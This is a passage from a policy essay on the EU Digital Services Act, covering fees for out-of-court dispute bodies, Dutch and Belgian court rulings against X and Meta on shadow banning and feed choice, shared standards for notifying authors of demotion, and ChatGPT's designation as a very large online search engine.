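The charity would pay nothing to bring its dispute, because all eleven certified bodies are free for users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The DSA does allow a body to charge users a small fee, which they get back if they win. Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) says that losing users don't have to cover the platform's costs unless they acted in bad faith.

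Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this arrangement departs from the research behind it. They write from the perspective of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which convenes a working group of platforms on the subject. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game, then added an outside body to which players could take disputes. Platforms' decisions became more accurate with this body in place. But complainants had to pay a substantial fee, and the platform refunded it and paid the body only if the complaint succeeded. The body's decisions also bound the platform.

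An invented example shows the reasoning behind the fee. Suppose a complaint costs €10, refundable if it succeeds, and the author values winning at €20. Complaining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three, the point at which the expected gain and expected loss are both €6.67. The fee therefore deters authors with hopeless cases. The platform pays the body only for disputes that the platform loses, so it saves money by getting decisions right.

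According to Sullivan and colleagues, the Commission's first draft of the DSA used this model. The final law made decisions non-binding, partly because critics feared that a binding system would privatise the courts, and made the user's fee nominal and optional. Competition then removed the fee, because users can choose which body hears their case and a body that charges €10 loses them to one that charges nothing. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and an Italian body dropped its planned €10 fee. A Hungarian body did charge about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. The official reason was to make access easier, but two other bodies were also accepting disputes in Hungarian.

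Sullivan and colleagues conclude that a fee structure meant to improve quality has given way to one that encourages quantity. They have a point about incentives. If a body charges a platform €90 for every dispute, the platform pays the same whether its original decision was right or wrong. The body also earns more when it handles more disputes, and a reputation for siding with users might attract them. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, likewise stressed in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that platforms usually pay whatever the outcome, and asked for common standards of expertise and procedure.

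However, the experiment can't show that free access prevents the present system from improving moderation. It tested a system with binding decisions, so platforms' freedom to ignore decisions in the present system could equally explain the lack of improvement. Platforms also still have some financial reason to be accurate, as long as people they treat wrongly are more likely to complain. The centre upheld nearly half of the removals and about two-thirds of the suspensions it reviewed, which doesn't suggest that it simply sides with whoever brings the dispute.

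The dispute bodies see the problems differently. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), by their association, ODS Network, calls for a process that works reliably, users who know their rights and stable funding. Hughes, the chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, presents free or nearly free access as one of the things that made Article 21 revolutionary in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026). Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, attribute much of the system's weakness to platforms that take little part or share little information. Two of them work for User Rights, another dispute body. Each side has money at stake, and Sullivan and colleagues are right that the argument needs an empirical study. Regulators could randomly assign users a refundable fee of €0, €5 or €10 and compare how many sound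 and weak complaints each fee deters.

Fees would probably deter more complaints about demotion than about removal, because the author usually has less to gain. If lifting a demotion were worth €2 to someone, they would need a better than 83% chance of winning to justify paying a €10 fee that is refunded only if they win. Free disputes are therefore important for ranking, and they need not overwhelm the system. If a platform demoted ten million posts a day and one author in 100,000 went to a dispute body, there would be 36,500 disputes a year, fewer than the centre received in its latest year. At €90 each, they would cost the platform about €3.3 million.

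## What have courts ordered platforms to do?

A court can order a platform to lift a penalty and make it pay for each day it refuses, whereas a dispute settlement body can only recommend lifting the penalty. Courts in the Netherlands and Belgium have ruled against platforms in three disputes about reach and ranking. In two, a person sued because the platform had secretly made their posts harder to find. In the third, a digital rights group sued on behalf of readers who wanted to choose their own feed.

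### An account missing from search

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal researcher in Amsterdam with about 20,000 followers on X, posted a link to a news article about an EU bill against child sexual abuse. The article reported criticism that scanning hundreds of millions of people's chats would be disproportionate. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's software flagged it as possible child exploitation and delisted the account from search. Mekić learned of the delisting from other users, not from X.

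According to *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024), Mekić then emailed X several times and got a general statement about its policy. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a restriction, which X had since reversed. Mekić sued without a lawyer, using an EU procedure for claims under €5,000. He asked the court to rule that X had broken its contract and the DSA. He also wanted a proper point of contact at the company, a statement of reasons and $1.87, the part of his paid X subscription that covered the days when X was hiding his account.

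X admitted the mistake but denied that it owed users a place in search results. It argued that search was not an essential part of the service and that its terms let it limit access to features. On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that those terms were unfair under EU consumer law because they allowed X to suspend a paid service without a valid reason. The court also compared Mekić's 20,000 followers with X's 64 million users in Europe. Being easy to find mattered because almost none of the people he might reach followed him.

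The judge also rejected X's arguments about Article 17. The article covers restrictions on "specific items of information", and X said that it had restricted an account, not a post. The judge replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. X said it had sent Mekić three messages, but passages that Techdirt translated show why these were not enough. In the first, X didn't say that it had taken any measure. It couldn't prove that the second had arrived, and in the third it didn't explain how to challenge the decision. X also argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate, but the judge found no such exception in the Act.

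*District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that Mekić won the $1.87, his costs and an order requiring X to provide a point of contact. The court refused to order a statement of reasons because X had by then explained the restriction and lifted it. This weakens the remedy, because a platform can stay silent until someone sues and then avoid an order by explaining itself during the case.

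### Getting the platform's records

The same court had ruled in a second case the day before, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, without saying why they want it. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) explain in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion written free of charge for the appeal, that personal data include a company's assessments of someone, such as a label that software puts on their account, and the log of what the company did to the account.

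Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this gives them a right to an explanation of how the particular decision was made. A person without technical training must be able to understand it, so a mathematical formula isn't enough.

These rights can help authors who suspect a demotion but have received no statement of reasons. If they ask for their data, the platform must answer, and a complete answer should include any recorded penalty. But the GDPR protects only human beings, so the cancer charity whose leaflet was mistaken for near-nudity could not make such a request about its own account.

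The court ordered X to hand over Mekić's data or pay €4,000 a day. X then supplied notes from Guano, its internal moderation log, with large parts blacked out, and appealed, arguing that the hidden parts contained trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) summarises how the court dealt with each kind of entry.

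| What X had blacked out | Could X keep it secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for content unsuitable for work | No | X described a general risk of evasion, with no concrete sign of one in this case |
| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability, not how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | No | There were few of them, and some were out of date |
| Account security data | No | Mekić already knew most of it |
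| Names of employees | Yes | They were other people's personal data, and Mekić didn't want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | Bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X reacts, and the date was enough for Mekić |

The court accepted X's argument about the timestamps, where X could explain a specific danger, but ruled against it where it described a danger in general terms. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*, the ruling also clarified people's rights of access when software makes moderation decisions. The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling applies Article 15 without reinterpreting it and shows that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

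X had hidden the account for a few days, and it took Mekić two and a half years to win this ruling. Meanwhile, the Dutch consumer authority declined to act against X. Van Bruggen explained that the authority may give a complaint lower priority if a civil court is already dealing with it. This saves public money but leaves one user to enforce the law against a large company.

### A politician's lost reach

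Mekić's friends could type his name into X's search box to show that X had delisted him. A demotion is much harder to prove, as Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, discovered. In early 2021, Meta decided that posts on his Facebook page broke its rules on hate speech, dangerous organisations and bullying. It removed posts, put warnings on the page and, without telling him, showed the page's posts to fewer people.

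The politician Vandendriessche accused Meta of breach of contract, political discrimination and unlawful profiling over a shadow ban. A lower court ruled that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction, but the Ghent Court of Appeal took the case. While the case was pending, Vandendriessche obtained an interim order requiring Meta to lift the shadow ban or pay €1,000 an hour (Stolle, 2024, *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*).

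The final judgment, on 3 June 2024, relied heavily on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision in some cases, such as when a contract requires it, but the person must then be able to get human review, give their view and contest the decision. The court decided that the shadow ban affected Vandendriessche seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, because a politician needs to reach people, but that removing posts and adding warnings did not. Meta couldn't show that a human had been involved in the ban, and Vandendriessche had no way to contest it.

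Meta had also broken its GDPR duty to tell users properly about automated decisions. The court examined four of the removed posts and found that Meta had applied its own rules correctly to three. It still ruled all four removals unlawful because Meta hadn't met this duty.

The court also found that Meta had not acted in good faith, as Belgian contract law requires. One reason was that the shadow ban reduced the page's unpaid reach but did not restrict its advertising. This gave the impression that Meta chose only penalties that cost it nothing or even earned it money. Vandendriessche had bought advertisements to reach his own followers. The court awarded him €27,279, taking into account these costs and the harm the warnings had probably done to his reputation.

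However, the court awarded advertising costs only for 2021. Meta said it had lifted the shadow ban at the end of that year. Vandendriessche replied that his reach had risen since but was still far below its 2020 level. Meta answered that reach also depends on what a page posts, how often, and how followers react. It added that in 2021 it had reduced the distribution of social content across the platform. The court found this convincing and held that Vandendriessche had not proved that the ban continued.

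Such figures prove little. Suppose a page's posts reached 10,000 people on average before a shadow ban, 4,000 during it and 7,000 afterwards. The drop from 10,000 to 7,000 could mean that the platform kept part of the penalty, or that it cut the reach of all such pages by 30%. Figures for similar pages would help show which happened, but the platform has those and the author doesn't. Leerssen concludes that people who suspect a subtle demotion may struggle to prove it in court and will need help from regulators, auditors and researchers. An author can also ask for the moderation log under Article 15, which should be better evidence than view counts if the platform records demotions there.

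### Does a duty to explain help trolls?

Techdirt called the Mekić ruling good news for trolls, people who post mainly to provoke others. Internet forums began using shadow bans to deal with them. If a forum bans trolls openly, they create new accounts, and other users find it hard to ignore them. But if it secretly hides their posts from everyone else, they think nobody cares and may give up. Notifying trolls of the ban removes the secrecy it depends on and gives them a decision to argue about.

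The objection is largely right about the law. Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content and cases where an authority has ordered a platform to act against illegal content. Neither exception covers someone who posts insults for fun. Small forums have the strongest objection, because they have few moderators and must still follow Article 17, although they are exempt from the duty to run a complaints system.

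Secrecy achieves less on large platforms. Irion and colleagues point out that users can often check whether a platform has removed their posts or hidden them from search, so determined trolls will find out anyway. A log of penalties shows what the system decided but not how it detects violations. The detection methods are complex and keep changing, so they would be difficult to reconstruct. Platforms can also ask for proof of identity if they doubt who is requesting data, which may deter people who use fake accounts.

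The possible number of notices is still a fair concern. Irion and colleagues cite X's figures for the Netherlands, where the platform took about 4.5 million measures under its own rules from October 2024 to March 2025. About 97% were against spam and platform manipulation. The commercial exception may cover many of these, but probably not all.

If platforms could hide penalties from trolls, they would also hide them from people they had mistaken for trolls, or worse. X's software had put Mekić, a critic of a child protection bill, in the same category as child abusers, and an honest notice might have let him correct this within days. Leerssen suggests that courts could eventually exempt the mildest measures or interpret the spam exception broadly, but doubts that this is urgent while platforms explain so little. Lawmakers could also let platforms delay a notice by a few weeks for accounts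 with a record of abuse. Trolls would have no audience during the delay, and anyone punished by mistake would still find out when it ended.

### A feed that stays selected

Two articles of the DSA give users a choice of feed. Article 38 requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. When a platform offers several options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred option at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the part of the app where the ranked items appear.

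Facebook and Instagram had non-profiled feeds, but people had trouble finding them, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone opened another section or restarted the app. In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because its EU base is in Dublin. Talks with Meta then failed, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam that September, a few weeks before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October. It argued that public debate suffers if people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

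On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the old design, which made people select the non-profiled feed again each time they opened the app, did not comply with Article 27(3). The article doesn't explicitly require a platform to remember what a user selected. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning that people who move to another part of an app have not deliberately chosen to go back to profiling. The court also found that making them repeat their choice leads to "choice fatigue", which breaches Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

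The court gave Meta two weeks to make the apps save the choice and to make the control easy to reach on Facebook's home page, in both apps' Reels video sections and on the home page of Instagram's Android app. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million.

Meta had argued that any order should end with the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri takes these two arguments together as a sign that Meta never meant to comply. That goes too far, because lawyers often make alternative arguments that contradict each other. But Meta did overestimate the time needed, since most Dutch users had the new design about three months after the ruling.

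Users didn't get the changes in time for the election. The day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the orders until 31 December. It explained that a judgment usually takes effect while an appeal is pending, unless the losing party shows that its interest in a delay outweighs the other party's interest in enforcement. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026 but left about 4% of users on the old design until mid-March, saying that it was still fixing faults.

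On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders. It held that the case was still urgent after the election because it concerned people's freedom to gather information. The judges didn't have to decide whether the lower court had read the DSA correctly, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to that reading, saying it would pursue them in full proceedings. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* quotes the judges as confirming that Meta's conduct was unlawful, but the English translation of the judgment has the word "alleged" before the quoted phrase.

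Bits of Freedom got only part of what it asked for. The judges thought a small arrow beside "For You" was a clear enough way to reach the other feed on iPhones. They also declined to consider its complaint that the non-profiled version lacked important features, because the group had attached no claim to it. They doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, but Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50.

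Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but doesn't reconsider the facts. The appeal was still pending in late August, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). By then Meta appeared to be following all the orders, though the two sides still disagreed about whether it had complied on time. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users could go back to the design that other Europeans have.

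Even a visible change to an app was hard to verify. Bits of Freedom's staff tested the apps repeatedly for months. When they saw an old screen, they couldn't tell whether Meta was introducing the change in stages, experimenting with different designs, dealing with a fault or ignoring the order for some users. They needed help from users, lawyers and technical experts.

The Dutch orders apply only in the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there. On 5 May 2026, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram under Articles 25 and 27(3) (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). These could lead to changes across the EU. During the Dutch case, Meta had said that the Commission and European regulators should deal with the issue, not national courts. In July, Meta asked a court to halt the Irish regulator's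 investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

### Can a recommendation be a "decision"?

Data protection law might give readers more control than the DSA does. On 17 September, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). According to the EDPB, showing someone particular content through a recommender system may count as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably when it can have serious consequences for them.

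The Ghent court applied Article 22 to an author whose posts Meta had demoted, while the Board is discussing the person who sees the feed. The order of someone's cookery videos will rarely have serious consequences, but a stronger case might be a recovering gambler whose feed keeps filling with betting videos. If Article 22 applied, the platform would need a legal ground for the decision, such as the gambler's explicit consent, and would usually have to let the gambler reach a human and contest it. Nobody could review every feed by hand, but a reviewer could delete the gambler's supposed interest in betting from the profile behind the feed.

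The guidelines also tell platforms to present the profiled and non-profiled options equally and not to push people towards profiling. While someone uses the non-profiled feed, the platform should stop collecting and processing their data to profile them. The Dutch orders don't go that far, because a platform could obey them and still build a profile in the background. The final text adds that platforms should honour users' choices, which the summary of the draft in EDPB (2025) did not mention.

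Meta objected to the draft, arguing that the Board was misinterpreting the GDPR and exceeding its remit by using data protection to regulate content. The Board does have authority over profiling, which uses personal data regardless of the content. But Meta has a point about Article 22, because whether a recommendation has serious consequences often depends on what it recommends. The Board says only that the possibility "cannot be excluded", and its guidelines don't bind courts. None of the rulings in these three disputes applied Article 22 to what a reader sees.

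## Can different products share one standard?

Courts required X to open its moderation log for Mekić and Meta to make its Dutch apps remember a user's choice of feed, but neither ruling binds TikTok or Google. Someone who posts the same video on three apps might get a full notice of demotion from one, a vague warning from another and nothing from the third. A common standard could end these differences if one set of rules can fit products that rank content differently.

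### What a standard could fix

A standard could set the vocabulary of ranking, the process that platforms owe people, the metrics for measuring results, or the results themselves. For demotion, a shared vocabulary would define "demotion", and a shared process would require notice and review. A shared metric might be the percentage of views that a demoted post loses. A standard for results might require that no more than 2% of a platform's demotions be wrong.

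Different products can share vocabulary and process fairly well because both depend on what the company did and why. When a company judges that a video, web page or shop listing breaks its rules and ranks it lower for that reason, it makes the same kind of decision in each case, and the publisher needs much the same information to respond.

Metrics depend on how people use the product. Suppose a policy moves an item from second place to fifth. In a video app where people swipe through a hundred clips, nearly everyone still sees it. On a search page, its share of clicks might fall from 15% to 5%. A chatbot that cites only the top three sources no longer cites it.

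Ranking weights are also hard to compare across platforms. One platform might give a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, while another uses 0.5 and 5. The two formulas are equivalent, because doubling every weight changes no post's position. Identical weights can also produce very different feeds if one platform's users reply often and the other's rarely do. Metrics of the company's own conduct, such as the typical delay between a demotion and its notice, are easier to compare.

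Standards for outcomes are the hardest to share, because products have different purposes. Singh (2020), in *Charting a Path Forward*, found that the goals of ranking systems varied between platforms and that there were no agreed standards for their fairness. Some experts wanted platforms to favour truthful information, while others gave priority to preventing racial discrimination, to diverse sources or to competition. One system can hardly do all of this. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds with vehicles, which engineers build for different environments and purposes. Feeds could still have some rules in common, just as lorries and motorcycles both need working brakes.

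### A shared vocabulary in practice

The DSA Transparency Database is the largest test so far of a shared vocabulary. Platforms fill in fixed fields, and must choose most answers from lists that the Commission wrote. The fields include the type of restriction, whether the ground was illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, the category of violation, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. For a visibility restriction, the options are removal, disabled access, demotion, an age limit, limits on interaction, a label and "other".

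Fixed lists let anyone combine millions of statements from a marketplace and a social network, but they don't ensure that platforms use the terms in the same way. Suppose three platforms each keep a suggestive video out of recommendations and leave it on its author's page. One could record a demotion, because fewer people will see the video. Another could record disabled access, because the video can't enter the recommended feed, and the third could choose "other". A chart of their answers would then show three different practices, even though all three platforms did the same thing.

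The automation field has the same weakness. If a person approves a list of banned phrases and software applies it to a million posts, a platform could call those decisions fully or partly automated. X might report an implausibly high share of manual decisions because it interprets the options very loosely, though careless reporting is at least as likely. The Commission could prevent many of these differences by publishing worked examples for each option, but it would need to add a field to record how far a platform lowered a post.

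The Commission has also prescribed templates for the transparency reports that companies must publish under the DSA. Companies have had to collect figures in this form since July 2025, using categories that match the database's. An outsider can therefore check a company's totals against its individual filings.

### Who has written standards, and who checks them

Fourteen civil-society groups, including Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the current edition of the Santa Clara Principles in 2020 and 2021. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023) followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries, although Global Partners Digital (2023) reported that the first draft was widely criticized for drawing on a narrow range of views. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose members are technology companies, wrote the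 framework that became the international standard *Information technology — The safe framework* (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The DSA also provides for voluntary codes of conduct. Of these, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which grew out of an earlier industry code, bears most directly on ranking. In the United States, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (March 2025) sets out proposals by a group of researchers, technologists and policy experts. The institute turned these proposals into a bill for state legislatures to copy, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025).

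| Standard | What it asks for on ranking | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara Principles | Published rules on demotion, notice, and appeal to someone who did not make the decision | No official body, though outside groups publish scorecards of companies |
| UNESCO's guidelines | Notice, reasons and appeal for special limits on recommendation, plus regular public audits | National regulators, where a country adopts them |
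| ISO/IEC standard | General commitments on handling harmful content and conduct, which each company meets in its own way | The company, for internal use |
| EU disinformation code | An explanation of the main ranking criteria, and options for users | DSA auditors, for the commitments that a very large service has signed |
| Better Feeds | Disclosure of inputs and weights, feeds that serve users' long-term interests, and year-long experiments | Independent auditors and, under the model bill, the state's attorney general and courts |

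The Santa Clara Principles and UNESCO's guidelines both separate demotion under a policy from ordinary ranking. The principles cover "algorithmic downranking" only when a company does it because someone broke the rules, and UNESCO's guidelines distinguish special limits from "organic/algorithmic" recommendation. This is similar to Leerssen's distinction between moderation and curation, but the agreement isn't fully independent because Leerssen contributed to the process behind the principles.

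Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, endorsed the Santa Clara Principles after 2018, but before the current edition extended them to actions such as downranking. The endorsements are therefore limited evidence that these companies support notice of demotion. The current edition also advises companies to provide appeals for the most severe restrictions first, such as removals and suspensions, so a company could follow that advice for years without offering appeals for demotion.

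The ISO/IEC standard is the most flexible of the five. According to its introduction, rigid rules would probably be too broad or too narrow, so the standard keeps the commitments uniform and lets the methods vary. Companies can choose among three levels of assessment based on their size and their product's impact. The standard is free and 26 pages long, which makes it useful to a small firm that has never written down its procedures. But two companies could both follow it while one notifies every demoted author and the other notifies none. Outsiders might never learn of this difference, because the standard does not cover public reporting.

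The EU's code gains force when a very large service signs it, because the service's annual audits must then cover its commitments. However, companies choose which commitments to sign, and X left the code's predecessor in 2023. The DSA also directs the Commission to promote voluntary technical standards, including one on how platforms present their main ranking parameters.

### Better Feeds and the limits of a shared metric

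Better Feeds is mainly about readers. The model bill targets ranking that maximises engagement, and it doesn't require a platform to notify an author of a demotion or hear an appeal. The institute rejects the idea that people must choose between a feed built to maximise engagement and a chronological one. A platform could still personalise its feed, but by default it would have to serve "long-term user value", meaning what users say they want on reflection.

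The model bill makes weights easier to compare by requiring platforms to sort them into four groups by importance. If a formula has 60 weights, the top group has 15. Readers could then see whether replies are among the most important signals on two platforms that use different scales. But they would lose a lot of detail. In X's August code, the weight on reports was almost twelve times the weight on copying a link, and both could fall in the top group.

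Platforms would also have to run long-term holdout experiments, in which some users keep the old ranking for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the changes. Suppose a platform asks users whether their time on it was well spent. If 62% of the holdout group say yes at the end of the year, compared with 58% of other users, the year's changes probably made the service worse by that measure. A short test might miss this, because a change that gradually annoys people can still increase clicks in its first week.

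The bill standardises the experiment but lets each platform choose its own metrics of long-term value. The results would therefore show whether a platform had improved, but not whether it was better than another. For example, a score of 62% for time well spent can't be compared with another platform's 70% for learning something useful. This division is sensible, but companies could choose a flattering metric. To limit this, the bill requires them to base their metrics on what users tell them, such as survey answers, or on predictions of those answers, and to publish the results after an independent audit.

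The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* counts nearly a hundred state and federal bills on algorithmic systems since 2023, including some about shadow bans. Legislators have copied parts of Better Feeds. According to the institute, HB 171 includes Better Feeds' rules on transparency and user choice but not its default feeds or holdout experiments. A Minnesota bill includes long-term assessments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) would require platforms to publish their inputs and weights. Senators sent it to a panel on AI and social media in February.

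### One rule, three products

A single rule on notice of demotion might read:

> If a provider decides that an item, account or website falls under one of its policies, and for that reason makes it less likely to appear, the provider must promptly notify the publisher. The notice must state what the provider has restricted, under which rule, when the restriction began, how long it will last, and how to contest the decision.

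The rule could keep the DSA's exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Suppose a dietitian publishes a video and a web page about fasting, and three companies each have a policy against risky diet advice.

The rule fits a short-video feed easily. The app decides that the video is risky and keeps it out of recommendations. "Less likely to appear" covers this, whether the company calls it demotion, delisting or ineligibility. The dietitian has an account where the app can send a notice, and the dietitian can reply that the video warns people against long fasts.

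A search engine may have no record of who runs the website, because it found the page by following links and the dietitian never signed up. It could let website owners prove that they control a site and then show them any penalties in force, much as Google's Search Console does for penalties that its staff impose by hand. The notice also has to describe the measure differently, because the search engine might rank the page lower for searches about weight loss but not for searches for the dietitian's name.

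Existing EU law may not require such a notice. Article 17 of the DSA covers hosting services, which store information for the people who provide it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that the DSA doesn't clearly place search engines in any of its three types of service. They argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries, but scholars haven't settled the question. Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right, a search engine that stores someone's query is not obviously hosting the dietitian's page, so the dietitian might still have no right to be given reasons.

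The chatbot is the hardest case, and EU regulators now face it in practice. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large online search engines (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, must comply with the extra duties by January 2027. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation.

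When ChatGPT searches the web, it gets pages from outside search providers and from partners, then writes one answer with links to some of its sources. The dietitian's page could drop out at several points, and the rule would apply differently at each:

- If the chatbot's maker keeps a list of sites that it won't cite on health, and adds the dietitian's site to it, the maker has made an individual finding and owes a notice.
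- If the outside search provider has already demoted the page, the chatbot's maker may never have seen it. The search provider made the decision, so it owes the notice.
- If the maker trains the model to prefer hospitals and public health agencies, it has made a general rule. It should publish the rule, but it has made no finding about the dietitian.
- If trainers mark down answers because they cite the dietitian's site in particular, the maker has made an individual finding, but it may not be able to say how long the effect will last or how to reverse it.

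The rule doesn't work when the chatbot answers without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse note that nobody can trace such an answer to particular sources, so the maker can't tell which publisher to notify. They cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If that is still roughly right, the rule wouldn't cover most of its answers.

Designation helps the study of these problems more than it helps individual publishers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, and that outside researchers should be able to investigate this effect. They explain that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and has not designated its chat function separately, but they think the chat function may still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

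The label also depends on whether a chatbot is part of another service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as X's chatbot Grok is. Two chatbots could therefore choose sources in the same way but have different duties. A rule that applies to anyone who restricts a publisher under a policy, whatever the type of service, would avoid this.

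### Who should write the rules?

Companies know where in their software a penalty takes effect, while outsiders often have to guess. But companies also have a reason to favor duties they already meet, and adoption by a standards body doesn't remove this conflict of interest. The ISO/IEC standard began as the companies' own specification, and the international committee adopted it through a procedure for existing documents. Standards bodies have a regular process for revising a text, but experts need time and money to take part, and large companies have more of both than users' groups do.

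Regulators can make a standard binding. They can also require every company to count in the same way, as the Commission did with its reporting templates. They are less suited to deciding what a good feed looks like, because a government that sets the goals of ranking gains influence over what people read.

Some scholars have suggested platform councils, in which users, experts or other members of the public advise on or decide a platform's rules. Kettemann and Schulz (2023), in *Platform://Democracy*, collected the views of more than 30 researchers from around the world and concluded that no single design works everywhere and that larger councils may be more legitimate but make decisions less effectively. A council can also make it unclear who is responsible, weaken regulators or make a company seem more ethical than it is. It may need confidential information to understand a ranking system,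 which limits what it can tell the public.

For an advisory council, independence matters more than size. Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council after a change of ownership, so the council could hardly restrain the new owner. Under Germany's law implementing the DSA, parliament sets up a council that covers all platforms and advises the national regulator. No platform can abolish it, though its advice isn't binding.

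Councils seem best suited to choices that a uniform rule handles badly. A regulator can require every platform to send notices, and a standards body can define "demotion" for web pages and videos. But deciding whether a feed for teenagers should measure long-term value by satisfaction, learning or sleep requires a judgment about what the product is for, and teenagers and their parents should help make it.

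### The case against uniform rules

Uniform rules could make platforms more alike. A knitting forum may demote politics, while a political forum may demote jokes, and people can choose between them. If both had to meet the same standard for a balanced feed, people would have less of a choice. A mistake in the standard would also affect every platform at once. UNESCO shares part of this concern, since one aim of its guidelines is to preserve a diversity of content standards and moderation systems.

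A rule about process allows most of this variety. The knitting forum can go on demoting politics if it publishes that policy and notifies the people it affects. But the duty can still influence moderation, since volunteers who have to explain every demotion may stop demoting posts, or may remove them instead if that is simpler.

Cost is a stronger objection. Suppose a system for notices and reviews costs €500,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company that earns €10 million, and 0.0005% for one that earns €100 billion. A large company might welcome a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more. The usual reply is to vary the duties by company size. The Santa Clara Principles set their detailed expectations for the largest or most mature companies, and UNESCO accepts that duties of notice and reporting may depend on size. This protects small firms but may leave their users with no review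 at all. Free, shared software for notices would help both the firms and their users, because much of the cost is in building the system.

Opponents of uniform rules also fear political pressure. If one committee defined "borderline content" for every platform, a minister who wanted criticism of a war demoted would have to persuade only that committee, not twenty companies. This is a good reason to keep such definitions out of a common standard, but a weaker argument against a common duty to give notice, because officials can already press companies one at a time in private. Under the Santa Clara Principles, a notice must name any state body that flagged the content or ordered the restriction, unless the law forbids it, so the content's author could learn of the pressure.

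The weak point of a standard for process is its list of exceptions. A government could keep the duty to notify users but add an exemption for "public security". Every platform following the standard could then demote critics of a war without telling them.

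## What do independent audits check, and what reaches the public?

Authors who hear nothing from a platform can't tell whether it demoted their content without notifying them, so someone with access to the platform's records has to check that it fulfils its duty to notify. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains that people have repeatedly called for outside verification because they doubt the figures platforms publish about themselves. The DSA's main response is a yearly audit by an independent firm. Auditors can inspect code, logs and internal documents that authors and readers never see, but their published reports so far contain much more about platforms' paperwork than about their feeds.

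### How the yearly audit works

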